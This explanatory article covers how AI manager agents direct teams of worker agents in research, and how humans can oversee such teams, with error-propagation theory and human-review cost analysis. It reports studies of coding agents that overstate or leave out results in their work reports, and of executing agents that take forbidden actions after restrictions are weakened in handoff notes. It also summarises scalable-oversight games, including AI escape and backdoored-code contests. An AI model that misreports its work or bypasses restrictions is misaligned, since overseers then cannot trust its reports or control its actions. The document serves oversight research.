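# Overseeing AI agents that direct teams of other AI agents in research

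## How an AI manager runs a research team, and what there is to oversee

A research team of AI agents is usually structured like a small organisation. One agent, the manager, takes a goal from a person, divides it into parts, assigns each part to another agent, called a worker, reviews the results and combines them into a report. Overseeing such a team means finding out whether the work is sound and whether the agents stayed within their limits. The person in charge often has only the final report to go on, which the manager wrote largely from other reports. Teams range from a manager with a couple of workers to the 10,000 agents used in one mathematics run. Some include automated alignment researchers, which are agents that run experiments on how to make AI systems safe.

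A *model* here is a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. A *tool* is something outside the model that the model can call by writing a request in a fixed form, such as a web search, a command line or a file editor. An *agent* is a model run in a loop, where it calls a tool, reads the result and picks the next call until it stops. The *context window* is the text the model can take into account at one time. It holds the instructions, the conversation so far and every tool result, and it has a fixed size, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). In the literature, the manager is also called an orchestrator, lead agent or main agent, and the worker a subagent or specialist.

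Managers have workers largely because a model's context window is limited, and its replies can get worse as the window fills with old material. Anthropic's guide *Building multi-agent systems* gives the example of a customer-support agent that looks up an order and gets more than 2,000 tokens of order history, of which it needs 50 to 100. A worker can do the lookup in its own window and send back only the relevant part. This keeps the manager's window clear, but it also creates a problem for oversight because most of the work never enters that window.

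Delegation also uses more tokens, typically 3 to 10 times as many as a single agent uses on an equivalent task, according to Anthropic. It says the main benefit of running workers in parallel is thoroughness rather than speed. Some teams it dealt with spent months building elaborate multi-agent systems, then found that better instructions for one agent worked just as well.

### One task from question to answer

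*AOrchestra* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) prints a manager's decisions, attempt by attempt, on a small research question. The task was to find a 2015 Metropolitan Museum of Art exhibition named after that year's Chinese zodiac animal, and count how many of the "twelve animals of the Chinese zodiac" on show have a visible hand.

The manager planned to find the exhibition, find the set of figures, look at the pictures and count. It divided this plan into five steps, gave them to one worker, added some background (2015 was the Year of the Ram) and chose the model the worker would run on. It also included guessed catalogue numbers for the twelve figures, which were wrong. The worker, on its own with a limit of 50 steps, looked up the numbers and reported that they belonged to unrelated works. The manager's second assignment therefore ruled those numbers out and suggested a different range.

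The manager gave out more assignments because workers kept hitting tool errors or coming back without a count. The fifth worker ran out of time, but not before noting that long sleeves hide the snake's hands. The manager included this in the sixth worker's background as something that "previous analysis suggested". By the seventh attempt the manager's hypothesis was eleven figures out of twelve, and it used further assignments to check whether the monkey, the dog or the pig might have paws instead of hands. On the tenth attempt it stopped and answered 11, which is correct. The run cost about three dollars. A bigger job follows the same loop, except that several workers run at once and the last step, synthesis, produces a document instead of a number.

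Someone who saw only the answer "11" would not know that it rests in part on an observation by a worker that never finished, or that the manager had described the figures as probably Tang dynasty in its second assignment and as Qing dynasty jade in its third. They also could not tell whether the manager stopped because it had enough evidence or because it had reached the system's limit of ten attempts. None of this made the answer wrong, but if it had been wrong, an auditor would have had to check these points.

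### The manager's choices, written formally

At each step an agent is in some state *s*, which includes everything it has seen so far. It takes an action *a*, gets back an observation *o*, and moves to a new state δ(*s*, *a*, *o*). For a lone agent the actions are things like running a command or opening a web page; call that set A_env. Ruan and colleagues describe a manager as an agent with two further kinds of action:

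A_manager ⊇ A_env ∪ {Delegate(·), Finish(*y*)}

Delegate starts a worker, and Finish ends the run with the answer *y*. Calling a worker is another tool call, and the worker's report arrives where a command's output would. This is convenient for engineers but can mislead anyone checking the work. The formalism uses the same letter for the test output a manager observes when it runs tests itself and for the model's account of that output it receives when it delegates the testing.

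AOrchestra restricts the manager further by removing its environment actions. The manager can only Delegate and Finish, so it can't open a file to check a report itself. If a report looks doubtful, its only option is to send another worker and read another report.

The objective in this formalism is to maximise the expected value of 1{success} − λ · cost, where the first term is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails, and λ sets the weight of cost. The formula doesn't penalise breaking rules or leaving behind work that nobody can check. *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (Masters, Vellanki and colleagues, 2025) proposed a fuller model, a game in which the manager and its workers (people or AI agents) each see only part of the situation. In this game, the manager does lose reward for violating constraints. It sees the task graph and the chat history, but it may not see the contents of files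 or workers' detailed logs. To see those, it has to choose to Inspect a particular task instead of taking another action, such as assigning or decomposing a task.

### What a worker receives and what it returns

AOrchestra defines a worker as Φ = (I, C, T, M), where I is the instruction, with the objective and success criteria; C is the context, the background that the manager has selected; T is the set of tools; and M is the model. The worker sees I and C, acts only through T, and typically returns a short summary of its result, relevant files or references, and, if something failed, error messages or logs. In Ruan and colleagues' experiments, a separate model read each worker's trace and summarised it in five to ten bullet points.

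C, the background the manager gives its workers, is the hard part to get right. On 50 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of practical questions that need web search and file handling, the team got 86% right when workers received no background, 84% when they received the manager's whole history, and 96% when the manager selected what to pass on. Selection produced only five or six more correct answers than the alternatives, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, the result is evidence against passing everything on to avoid losing information.

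Commercial toolkits draw the boundary in much the same place. According to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, the documentation for building agents on Claude, a worker normally starts with:

- its own standing instructions and the text of the assignment
- the project's general instruction file
- definitions of the tools it may use

A worker doesn't get the manager's conversation, the results of the manager's tool calls or the manager's own standing instructions, so the manager must include in the assignment any file path, error message or earlier decision the worker needs. The exception is a "fork", a worker that starts from a copy of the manager's whole conversation. Only the worker's final message returns to the manager, which may summarise it before the person reads it.

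The worker's searches, its failed commands and the files it opened stay in its transcript, the full record of what it read, wrote and did. Anthropic's toolkit stores these transcripts in separate files, which persist independently of the main conversation until a clean-up period ends, but nobody has a reason to open them in the normal flow of work. Workers can also start their own workers, so one request can grow into a tree of agents unless the operator limits the tree's depth, the number of agents running at once, or the spending.

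*C* can be elaborate in real research. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a project that translated a body of mathematical physics into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The manager sets each worker's role, instructions, files and model, and may attach background notes. These can be style rules, a list of claims that earlier work refuted (with their counterexamples), or a scouting agent's memo listing useful existing lemmas. Without the memo, a proof-writing worker would have to repeat the scout's search.

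### Three ways to build the team, and one without a manager

AOrchestra is the flat design, in which one manager makes every decision and directs a single layer of workers. With the Gemini-3-Flash model, it answered 80% of GAIA's 165 questions correctly, against 66% for the best rival system on the same model. Much of its success comes from repeated attempts, since 34 of its correct answers took more than five. However, handoffs between workers can lose work. On command-line tasks, each new worker starts in a fresh software environment without the previous worker's installations. The manager therefore has to write down which steps worked and which failed, and the next worker repeats the successful ones from that description.

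*HTN-Orchestrate* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) splits the manager's job between a Planner and local orchestrators. The Planner keeps a tree of subtasks (HTN stands for hierarchical task network), and each leaf has its own orchestrator, which manages up to three workers at a time. Some links in the tree join a task to its subtasks, and others join sibling subtasks where one depends on another's result. The Planner waits until a subtask's prerequisites have finished before it decides whether to divide it further or send it to an orchestrator.

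By waiting to write later subtasks, the Planner can use what the team has already found. One question linked a 1993 role-playing-game supplement to a children's book by one of its authors, and that book to a radio station. After workers found the names of the supplement's four authors, the Planner wrote a subtask to check those four names. A version that planned everything in advance had to search for any children's-book authors with game credits, then compare that list with the list of the supplement's authors.

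At each decision the leaf's orchestrator can dispatch workers, wait, or terminate. Workers report on a template: the scope, the finding, a ledger that marks each constraint in the question as supported, contradicted or unresolved, the evidence with its source, a confidence between 0 and 1, and any conflicts between sources. Results then climb the tree by a recursive rule:

*y*(*v*) = Orchestrate(*v*) if *v* is a leaf; otherwise Synthesize(*v*, the results of all its children)

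In the experiments, the tree had at most two levels below the root. A finding from the bottom level therefore goes through three rewrites after the worker's report, first into the leaf's result, then into the parent's result and then into the final answer. When one subtask feeds another, the summary passed between them is limited to 6,000 characters. Subtasks that end without an answer are also marked "completed", so a tree full of completed subtasks is no evidence that any agent found anything. A separate field records whether a subtask was resolved, but the subtask that depends on it goes ahead either way, which is sensible when the aim is to produce an answer.

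On BrowseComp, a test of finding hard-to-find facts on the web, Deng and colleagues got 89.7% from the tree, 87.3% from a flat team and 73.9% from a single agent, all on the same underlying model. Most of the gain came from having a team. But on a benchmark of research problems in physics, the tree scored 46.0, while the flat team (35.8) did no better than the single agent (36.1).

Their most useful results for an overseer come from 200 BrowseComp questions, of which the system got 184 right and 16 wrong. The finished trees looked alike for right and wrong answers, with about four leaves each, but wrong answers had taken an average of 47.5 worker runs, against 21.0 for right ones. The Planner had also discarded and rebuilt the tree in half of the wrong cases, against 15% of the right ones. Sixteen wrong answers is a small sample, and hard questions naturally cause both long searches and errors.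 Even so, the number of worker runs would have given an overseer a hint about which answers to check, which the finished trees would not have done.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research*, took a different route with AiScientist, a system that turns a research specification into working machine-learning code. The manager reads short summaries and a compact map of the project's files, and the detail lives in the files. A specialist worker receives a directive and the map, opens whatever it needs, and returns two things:

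(summary, file changes) = worker(directive, map; files)

The summary goes to the manager and the changes go into the shared workspace. Agents can add to experiment logs but not overwrite them. The workspace keeps earlier versions of plans and analyses, but no history of short-lived control information.

When the researchers removed the shared files, the team's score on PaperBench, which asks agents to replicate machine-learning papers from scratch, fell by 6.4 points. On a set of data-science competitions, the share of tasks that earned a medal fell by 31.8 percentage points. The team still produced valid entries without the files, but it was much worse at improving them.

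Of the three designs, this one comes closest to leaving an audit trail, the linked records from which an outsider can reconstruct who decided what and on what evidence. The records are a by-product of trying to improve performance. In one 23-hour run, the system completed 74 experiment cycles and raised its validation score from 0.903 to 0.982, setting a new best 18 times. The logs can show that 0.982 was the best of a long series of tries, which a statistician would want to know and couldn't tell from the score alone. But the logs are limited as evidence because the agents being overseen write them. The output of a specialist's own helpers is also recorded only when it matters for later stages, and somebody has to judge whether it does.

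Some research teams have no manager. In *AutoScientists* (2026), agents post candidate directions on a shared forum, criticise each other's posts and vote on whether the discussion has converged. Once a majority says it has, the agents write their own team roster, and they reopen the discussion if progress stalls. In *Agora* (2026), which is even looser, participants share a public record built on Git, a version-control system that programmers use, but have no common conversation, manager or assigned roles.

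| Design | Who divides the work | What the top agent reads | Where the detail stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat manager (Ruan and colleagues) | The manager, one assignment at a time | Summaries, files, error messages | Worker traces |
| Tree (Deng and colleagues) | The Planner, then an orchestrator at each leaf | Syntheses of lower results | Worker reports and leaf results |
| Shared files (Chen and colleagues) | The manager, stage by stage | Short summaries and a map of the files | Project files |
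| Forum of equals (*AutoScientists*) | The agents, by discussion and vote | There is no top agent | Forum posts |

Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) lists the usual problems of teams that coordinate through a shared store: duplicate work, contradictory approaches, and loops in which two agents keep replying to each other without making progress. A team of equals discusses its choices where an overseer can read them, but no single agent is responsible for how the work is divided. With a manager, the overseer can ask one agent why a piece of work went to a particular worker, but all the team's information can also be lost at that one agent.

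### Losses at the handoffs

*Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) calls what a principal hands to an agent the *briefing leg* and what the agent reports back the *accounting leg*. Information is lost in both.

When briefing a worker, the manager may leave something out. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which models build AI agents to a stakeholder's requirements, traced failures back through the messages. In 29 of 292 builds (9.9%), the manager had a required field name but never included it in a message to the worker. This is a lower bound, because if the manager passed on a detail after the worker had written the code, the failure counted as the worker's mistake. The omissions clustered in compliance-review tasks, where the affected builds scored 0.18 on average and the others 0.44.

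Failures are easily lost when workers report back to the manager. *Lost in Delegation* (2026), a study of AI search, describes a manager that sent a worker to the World Bank's website for a GDP growth figure. The worker couldn't open the page because the site bars automated visitors. Unless the worker reports that failure, the manager can't tell whether the figure doesn't exist or the page didn't open.

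Most of what a worker does never appears in its report. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared agents' reports with their logs across 5,115 coding sessions and found that the reports referred to 9.4% of the actions. The typical session had 59 actions, and the typical report made four claims. Some omission is unavoidable, since a report that covered every action would be as long as the log. But reports were only about 1.6 percentage points less complete in sessions whose code a developer later had to change or remove, so a report's completeness is a poor indicator of whether the code will need fixing.

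Agents' reports can also overstate what the agents achieved. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes this as a gap between a real action and the broader outcome that the report claims for it. One agent ran a program that checks code for mistakes and cut its output down to the line giving the number of files checked, 236, and the time it took. That line shows that the check ran, but not what it found.

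Workers also need information from each other, but it has to go through the manager. If a security worker finds a flaw that affects an architecture worker's task, the manager has to notice the connection and pass the finding on. Anthropic warns that critical details are often lost after several such handoffs.

Summarising summaries may cause the most serious loss of information. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, built 56 small interactive worlds with hidden rules. In one condition, a single agent played eight rounds and kept its whole history. In the other, eight agents played one round each and passed on a note of at most 300 characters. All six models learned less in the chain, which after eight rounds had learned about as much as the single agent had after four. The character limit wasn't the main cause, because the designers could state every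 rule of a world within it.

Liu then changed one thing at a time. Replacing the agent each round did not hurt performance when the new agent got the full record. Summarizing the record once hurt performance, and repeatedly summarizing earlier summaries hurt it more. Notes of the same 300-character length recovered 70% to 82% of the loss, in the worlds where the loss was largest, when each note's writer could read the full record of all earlier rounds instead of the previous note and one round. Telling writers to record their evidence, or to keep a ledger of what they had confirmed and ruled out, changed little.

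Those percentages may not apply directly to research teams. Liu's agents were passing on knowledge they were still working out, and the loss disappeared in worlds that a model could learn within two rounds. Loss should therefore be a bigger problem when a worker reports a half-understood pattern in messy data, as in much research, than when it returns a finished lookup. The result also suggests that good report templates, like the ledger in HTN-Orchestrate, won't fix the problem on their own. The manager, or whoever writes the final report, needs to go back to the record.

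### Twenty subtasks, one report

A hypothetical project with one manager, 20 subtasks of 25 agent-hours each, and one final report would involve 500 agent-hours of work. A person following the work at the agents' own pace would need 12.5 weeks at 40 hours a week. Even if no subtask needed a follow-up, there would be 42 handoffs: the person's brief to the manager, 20 assignments, 20 worker reports and the final report. The person would take part in only the first and last. If worker reports left out as much as the coding reports above, nine in ten actions would already be missing from what the manager reads. The missing share would probably be higher, because those coding sessions had a median of 59 actions and 25 hours of work would include many more.

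An overseer of this project has to judge whether the right work was assigned, whether the result is true, and whether the agents kept to what was allowed. A project can do well on one of these and badly on another. The agents might complete twenty subtasks flawlessly as part of a bad plan, or they might reach a correct result using data they had no permission to use.

The plan and the 20 assignment texts are short enough for a person to read, but it is hard to know what a good plan would have looked like. *MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides reference plans for 166 work tasks, 89 in which delegation should help and 77 in which one agent is enough. It measures how often managers fail to delegate in the first group, how often they delegate needlessly in the second, and how well their assignments match the reference. Its overall index multiplies the match by the team's average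 advantage over a lone agent in success, speed and cost, on a scale where 50% means no advantage. The best model scored 24.6%. If its advantage was near zero, its assignments matched the reference only about half the time. The references are one group's judgement, and a different but sensible division of work would count as a miss, so the score doesn't mean that half of all delegation is wrong. It does show that the manager's plan needs review as much as the workers' output. In the 20-subtask project, the worst planning error might be a missing subtask, such as a control experiment, which no worker transcript would reveal.

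To check whether a result is true, someone has to open or rerun the files, data, code and sources behind the report. The overseer therefore needs provenance, a record of where each claim or number came from and the steps that produced it. A worker's statement that another agent verified the result is only a claim until somebody checks what the verifier ran. Anthropic says the most significant failure of verifying agents is early victory, where they run one or two tests, see them pass and declare success. It advises explicitly telling them to run the complete set.

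The result mostly doesn't show whether the agents kept to the rules. The evidence for that is in the transcripts, the permissions and the wording of the assignments. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens to a restriction as it passes down a chain of agents. A reviewing agent correctly noted that some approval was missing and that an action, such as sending a document outside the company, therefore had to wait. A second step turned the review into a handoff note, and an executing agent acted on the note. When the restriction went through unchanged, no executor broke it. When the note treated the approval as something for someone else to settle, the restriction lost its force in 77% of cases and the executor chose the forbidden action in 61%. Often the note still mentioned the missing approval as a caveat. The researchers steered the notes toward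 particular kinds of weakening and told executors to treat caveats as non-blocking, so the rates are evidence that such failures can happen but little guide to how often they do.

Sun and colleagues also tried two repairs on a set of damaged notes that had led to forbidden actions 85% of the time. Writing the full restriction back into the notes cut this to zero. Telling the executor to check for authorisation, without changing the notes, cut it to 1.6%, though 95% of the notes still had the restriction in its weakened form. In the 20-subtask project, the manager rewords a restriction from the person's brief 20 times. A worker whose copy reads like friendly advice may still do nothing wrong. An auditor who checked only that worker's actions would find no problem, and the next worker to get the same wording might be less careful.

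## Theory: how errors survive layers of delegation

Suppose each worker in the earlier project with 20 subtasks has a 5% chance of returning a wrong result. The manager reads all 20 reports and catches some of the errors. A short formula gives the chance that at least one error still reaches the person. Much of the theory of delegation concerns what happens when one of the formula's assumptions fails.

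### The survival formula

Let *n* be the number of subtasks, *p* the chance that a worker gets its subtask wrong, and *d* the chance that the manager catches and fixes a given error. An error survives only if a worker makes it and the manager misses it, which has probability *p*(1 − *d*). Each subtask therefore ends up sound with probability 1 − *p*(1 − *d*). If the subtasks are independent, all *n* are sound with that probability raised to the power *n*, so

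P(at least one error in the report) = 1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *d*))^*n*

With *n* = 20, *p* = 0.05 and no review (*d* = 0), the chance that at least one error survives is 64%. A manager that catches 80% of errors (*d* = 0.8) lowers it to 18%. If the manager cannot detect half of the errors and catches 80% of the rest, *d* falls to 0.4 and the chance rises to 46%.

The manager would have to catch about 95% of errors to get the chance down to 5%, and about 99% to get it down to 1%. The person can't tell what *d* is from the report, because the report can look clean whether there were no errors to find or the manager missed them all.

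The same arithmetic also works for a chain in which each agent passes the task to the next. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies it to the loss of the person's original intent. If each handoff loses 3% of that intent, a figure assumed for illustration, five handoffs lose 14% and ten lose 26%.

### What the formula assumes

Workers that run on the same model and read the same background will often fail together, so their errors aren't independent. This makes flawed reports rarer but worse. If all 20 workers always failed together, an unreviewed report would be flawed only 5% of the time, but everything in it would then be wrong. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) gives bounds that hold however the errors are related. The chance of failure is at least that of the least reliable stage and at most the sum of the chances for all stages. With *d* = 0.8, each subtask has a 1% chance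 of a surviving error, so the report's chance lies between 1% and 20%, and the formula's 18% is close to the worst case.

Workers also reuse each other's results. *Maat* (2026), which proposes automatic checks at the handoffs between agents, warns that an early defect can grow as later agents build on it. Under the strict rule that one surviving error spoils the report, an uncaught error does the same harm whether or not it spreads, but spreading makes catching an error less useful. A manager may correct the original result after three other workers have used it and leave their results unchanged.

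The formula also treats *d* as fixed, whereas *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) models errors that get harder to detect each time another agent rewrites them. Suppose the manager catches 80% of errors in ten of the subtasks but only 40% in the other ten, because another agent has already rewritten those results. The chance of a flawed report then rises from 18% to 33%.

Unequal difficulty among subtasks matters much less than unequal importance. If four subtasks each had a 25% chance of error and the other sixteen had none, the chance of at least one error without review would be 68% instead of 64%. But errors differ widely in their consequences. A single gap can invalidate a mathematical proof, while a wrong date may not change the conclusion of a literature review. If only a quarter of errors would change the report's conclusion, the chance of a wrong conclusion with *d* = 0.8 is about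 5%.

Lastly, a manager may catch an error but fail to fix it. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (Gutiérrez, 2025) gives repair its own probability. If a quarter of the manager's corrections fail, *d* effectively falls to 0.6 and the 18% rises to 33%. Gutiérrez also counts false alarms. A manager that wrongly flags 10% of sound results would raise about 1.9 false alarms per project and 0.8 correct flags, so most of its flags would be mistaken.

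### Shared blind spots

An obvious response to a weak reviewer is to add another, and Gutiérrez's model shows when this works. Let *c* be the share of errors that no reviewer of a given kind can see, and *s* the chance that one reviewer catches an error outside that blind spot. If the reviewers otherwise work independently and every catch leads to a repair, then after *m* reviewers the error rate per subtask is

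*p*[*c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *s*)^*m*]

More reviewers shrink the second term towards zero but leave *pc* untouched. In the 20-subtask project, with *s* = 0.8, the chance of a flawed report is:

| Number of reviewers | No shared blind spot | All blind to the same half of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 64% |
| 1 | 18% | 46% |
| 2 | 4% | 41% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 40% |

A modest correlation between a worker's errors and its reviewer's misses is enough to let this many errors through. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) considers a worker that errs with probability *p* and a reviewer that misses an error with probability *q*. The chance that the worker errs and the reviewer misses it is *pq* + ρ√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)), where ρ is the correlation between the two failures. With *p* = 0.05 and *q* = 0.2, the surviving error rate is 1% if the failures are independent. A correlation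 of 0.23 raises it to 3%, the same as with the half-blind manager. At 0.46, the highest correlation these two rates allow, the reviewer misses every error the worker makes. Experiments described later measure how correlated real models are.

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) explains why each later check catches a smaller share of the errors that reach it. Han gives each wrong answer its own probability α of fooling a check, so the share of wrong answers that pass *k* checks is the average of α^*k*. The first checks remove errors that are easy to see, so the fifth faces mostly errors that this kind of reviewer tends to miss.

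In Han's main example, half of the answers start out wrong, a check passes 30% of wrong answers on average, and two verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. If the checks were independent, 0.24% of accepted answers would be wrong after five checks. With the correlation, Han's model gives 4.7%, about 20 times as many. After ten checks, it gives about 3,000 times as many.

Checks also reject correct answers. In another of Han's examples, the share of accepted answers that are right peaks at 79% after five checks and falls to 62% after twenty, because the extra checks remove correct answers faster than they remove the remaining errors. Han calculated all of these figures from assumed distributions, not from real reviewers' logs, so the mechanism is more trustworthy than the numbers.

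Reviewers that run on different models can still miss the same error if they read the same evidence. Aksu proves that no set of reviewers can beat the best decision that their shared evidence allows. If a worker's summary leaves out a failed command, a manager that sees nothing else won't discover the failure by rereading the summary or asking three other agents to read it. The manager might discover it by opening the log or rerunning the code. AOrchestra's manager can't open files, so it is in a weak position as a reviewer.

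Shared errors can also make agreement a poor sign that an answer is right. Krishnamaneni and Kurni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, calculated every possible outcome for nine workers voting on one yes-or-no question. When each worker is wrong 20% of the time independently, the majority is wrong only 2% of the time. They then added a shared failure, such as a bad source that everyone reads, in 10% of cases. If workers are wrong 90% of the time during a shared failure, the majority is wrong in 12% of all cases but in 24% of the unanimous ones. Checking close votes then works slightly worse than checking the same number of votes at random. If workers are wrong 80% of the time during a shared failure, checking close votes works better. An overseer therefore needs to know how often workers err during shared failures to judge whether unanimity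 is reassuring.

Reviewers with different blind spots do help. In a simulation from *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026), four reviewers with independent blind spots cut the error floor from 0.25 to 0.14. Perfect audits of a random 40% of items cut it only to 0.22, because the original reviewer could already judge most of the audited items.

### Errors in the manager's plan

An error in the manager's own plan needs separate treatment, because it happens once and reaches every worker. If the plan is wrong with probability π, the chance of a flawed report becomes

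1 − (1 − π)(1 − *p*(1 − *d*))^*n*

With π = 0.05 and *d* = 0.8 this is 22%. If the manager catches every worker error, it falls to π, or 5%. The 5% is the more important number. Better workers and more careful review of their reports can't lower it, since all 20 workers may have done exactly what the manager asked.

*SemaClaw* (2026), which describes a framework for personal AI agents, notes that a manager's mistakes reach all the workers below before anyone can detect them. Giving each worker its own context window helps contain that worker's mistakes but doesn't make the manager's reasoning easier to see.

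*From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (2026) lists ways a plan can go wrong. It may omit a dependency between two subtasks or include a false one, split the work too finely or too coarsely, or require two alternative fixes to both succeed when one would be enough. Software can reject a malformed plan, but a plan with a false dependency is well formed, so the software runs it.

Workers catch some planning errors. In the museum task, the first worker found that the manager's guessed catalogue numbers were wrong because its assignment led it to test them. But no worker has a reason to report a missing control experiment, and the manager is unlikely to notice it because it reviews the reports against the plan that left the experiment out. For such omissions, *d* may be close to zero even if the manager reviews its workers' output very well.

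### The error amplification theorem

Banu turns the survival formula into a comparison between two kinds of team. In an independent team, *n* agents work on separate subtasks and a combiner merges their final outputs without checking them. In a centralised team, a hub sees all the outputs and the original division of the task, compares them, and catches each error with probability *d*. The amplification factor *A* is the team's chance of failure divided by *p*, the chance that a single agent fails on a single subtask. The theorem states that

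*A*(independent) ≤ *n*

*A*(centralised) ≤ *n*(1 − *d*)

The proof uses the union bound: the chance of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their chances. For an independent team that sum is *np*, and dividing by *p* leaves *n*. For a centralised team each term shrinks to *p*(1 − *d*). Banu assumes that workers err independently, that one surviving error makes the whole output fail, and that *d* is about the same for every subtask.

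In Banu's worked example, three coding agents each have a 10% error rate. Without review, the merged change fails 27.1% of the time, which is 2.71 times the rate for a single agent, so *A* is 2.71. A reviewer that catches half of the errors lowers the failure rate to 14.3% and *A* to 1.43. For the 20-subtask project, the exact value of *A* is 12.8 without review and 3.6 with a reviewer that catches 80% of errors (*d* = 0.8), compared with upper bounds of 20 and 4.

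The theorem shows that errors accumulate with the amount of work, and that a hub helps in proportion to *d*. It doesn't show that delegation itself multiplies errors, as the word "amplification" suggests. Its baseline is one agent doing one subtask, and a lone agent that did all 20 subtasks with the same error rate and no checking would also fail 64% of the time. The theorem takes *d* as given, so it doesn't establish whether a real manager catches 80% of errors or 8%. Banu also warns against inferring *n* or *d* from the amplification that Kim and colleagues measured on benchmarks (17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralised ones), which is a different ratio.

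### More AI layers between the person and the workers

Suppose the project adds a middle layer of four lead agents, each managing five workers and reporting to the top manager. Each lead has a 5% chance of adding an error when it combines results, and both layers catch 80% of the errors that reach them. If the two layers miss errors independently, the extra layer cuts the chance of a flawed report from 18% to 8%. If both are blind to the same half of errors and catch 80% of the rest, the extra layer raises that chance slightly, from 46% to 48%. The leads then catch few errors that the manager would have missed, and they can add errors of their own.

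Aksu gives a general version of this result. In a tree where each agent splits its task among three others and nobody checks anything, the chance of an error grows with the number of agents. If each worker and each combining step is right 95% of the time, the whole tree is right 81% of the time with one level of delegation, 51% with two and 13% with three. Aksu also proves that deep trees can stay reliable if independent checks cover every node. For a tree of 121 nodes and a target of 1% overall error, seven checks per node are enough if each check multiplies the odds of being right by four and each node starts with a 55% chance of being right. But the checks have to add new evidence, which similar models reading the same summaries wouldn't do.

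A middle layer can also lose information that the top agent needs. Krishnamaneni and Kurni put three leads between the nine voters and the top agent. When each lead passed up only its group's majority verdict, the error rate rose from 1.96% to 3.02%. For example, if the groups have two, two and zero votes for "yes", the top agent sees two of three groups in favour, although only four of the nine voters were. When the leads passed up the vote counts, the loss disappeared.

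Corrections can hide problems too. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) models layers that fix the output of the layers below, so the quality at the top hides how poor the raw work was. In its simulations, this masking grew as layers were added, and a policy based on a single quality score gave agents 36% too much authority. The simulator used the same assumptions as the theory, so these results check the theory's consistency but don't provide evidence about real teams.

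Another reason to add layers is that the AI at the bottom may be too capable for the person, or a weaker trusted model, to supervise directly. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of an even stronger one. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimated how often this would work.

They treat each step as a contest between a Guard, which tries to maintain oversight, and a Houdini, which tries to defeat it. Both have Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which a difference in rating predicts who wins. If the ratings are *G* and *H*, the Guard wins with probability

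1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

so a Houdini that is 400 points ahead wins ten times out of eleven. Each model has a general rating, taken from a public chatbot leaderboard, and a separate rating for each role in each game. To cover a gap in general ability in several steps, the designers divide it equally and multiply the Guard's chances at each step. One lost step means that the whole chain fails.

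Engels and colleagues played four games with 14 models, fitted lines to the results, and calculated the success rate at a gap of 400 general points with the best number of steps:

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Success rate | Who gains more from general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy among the players | 13.5% | Guard |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% | Guard |
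| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% | Houdini |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% | Guard |

Debate's rate is much less impressive than it looks, because a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time, while a Guard playing at random would almost never win the other games.

Each added step narrows the ability gap in every contest but adds another chance to fail. Suppose a model's rating in the game rises point for point with its general ability, and a Guard outrates a Houdini of equal general ability by 400 points. If the overseen model's general ability is 400 points above its overseer's, one step succeeds 50% of the time, two steps 58%, three 56% and four 52%. If Guards and Houdinis of equal general ability are instead evenly matched, one step across the same gap succeeds 9% of the time and two steps 6%. Engels and colleagues prove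 that one step is best in this evenly matched case, and their calculations suggest the same wherever the Houdini has the advantage. Nested oversight therefore works best on tasks that already favour the overseer.

The success rates depend heavily on extrapolation. The models' general ratings spanned only 274 points, so a 400-point gap lies outside the data, and the calculation assumes that the fitted lines continue without levelling off. The researchers tested only single steps, never a nested chain. Multiplying the steps' success rates treats the steps as independent, which leaves out any weakness that one overseer passes on to the next. The experiments date from early 2025 and used models far weaker than current ones, which deceived because they were instructed to. The percentages are poor forecasts for a present-day research team, but the conclusion that success depends on who has the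 advantage follows from the theoretical model and doesn't require those particular ratings.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) is more pessimistic about stacking AI supervisors in layers. It argues that if each supervisor can run any program and modify itself, no general procedure can determine whether a supervisor's verdicts will stay the same after its next modification, and adding another supervisor above it only moves the problem up a level. This argument rules out a guarantee that covers every such system, but it doesn't show how often a particular supervisor that isn't modified during a project will miss an error.

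## Theory: where a human check is worth its cost

Extra layers of AI review leave some errors in place, so a person has to check part of the work, and that person's hours usually cost far more than the agents' do. A human checkpoint is a point at which the work stops, or a result waits, until a person has reviewed it. It pays when

*p* × *c* × *L* > *R* + *W*

Here *p* is the chance that an undetected flaw has reached the checkpoint, *c* is the chance that the reviewer catches it, and *L* is the loss avoided by catching it there. *R* is the cost of the review, and *W* is the cost of delaying the work.

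### The plan and the worker reports

Suppose an agent-hour costs $22, about the rate in one of the research runs described later, and a reviewer's hour costs $150. The agents' work in the project with 20 subtasks of 25 agent-hours each then costs $11,000.

Suppose also that 10% of plans have a flaw that would make the whole run worthless, and that a reviewer who spends two hours on the plan catches 70% of such flaws. The review saves an expected 0.10 × 0.70 × $11,000 = $770 and costs $300, so it is worth doing if the delay it causes costs less than $470. Ignoring delay, the review breaks even when just under 4% of plans have such a flaw.

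The same review is worth less the later it happens. Halfway through the run, it can save only half of the agents' work, or $385. Once the agents have used about 61% of their hours, the review costs more than it can save.

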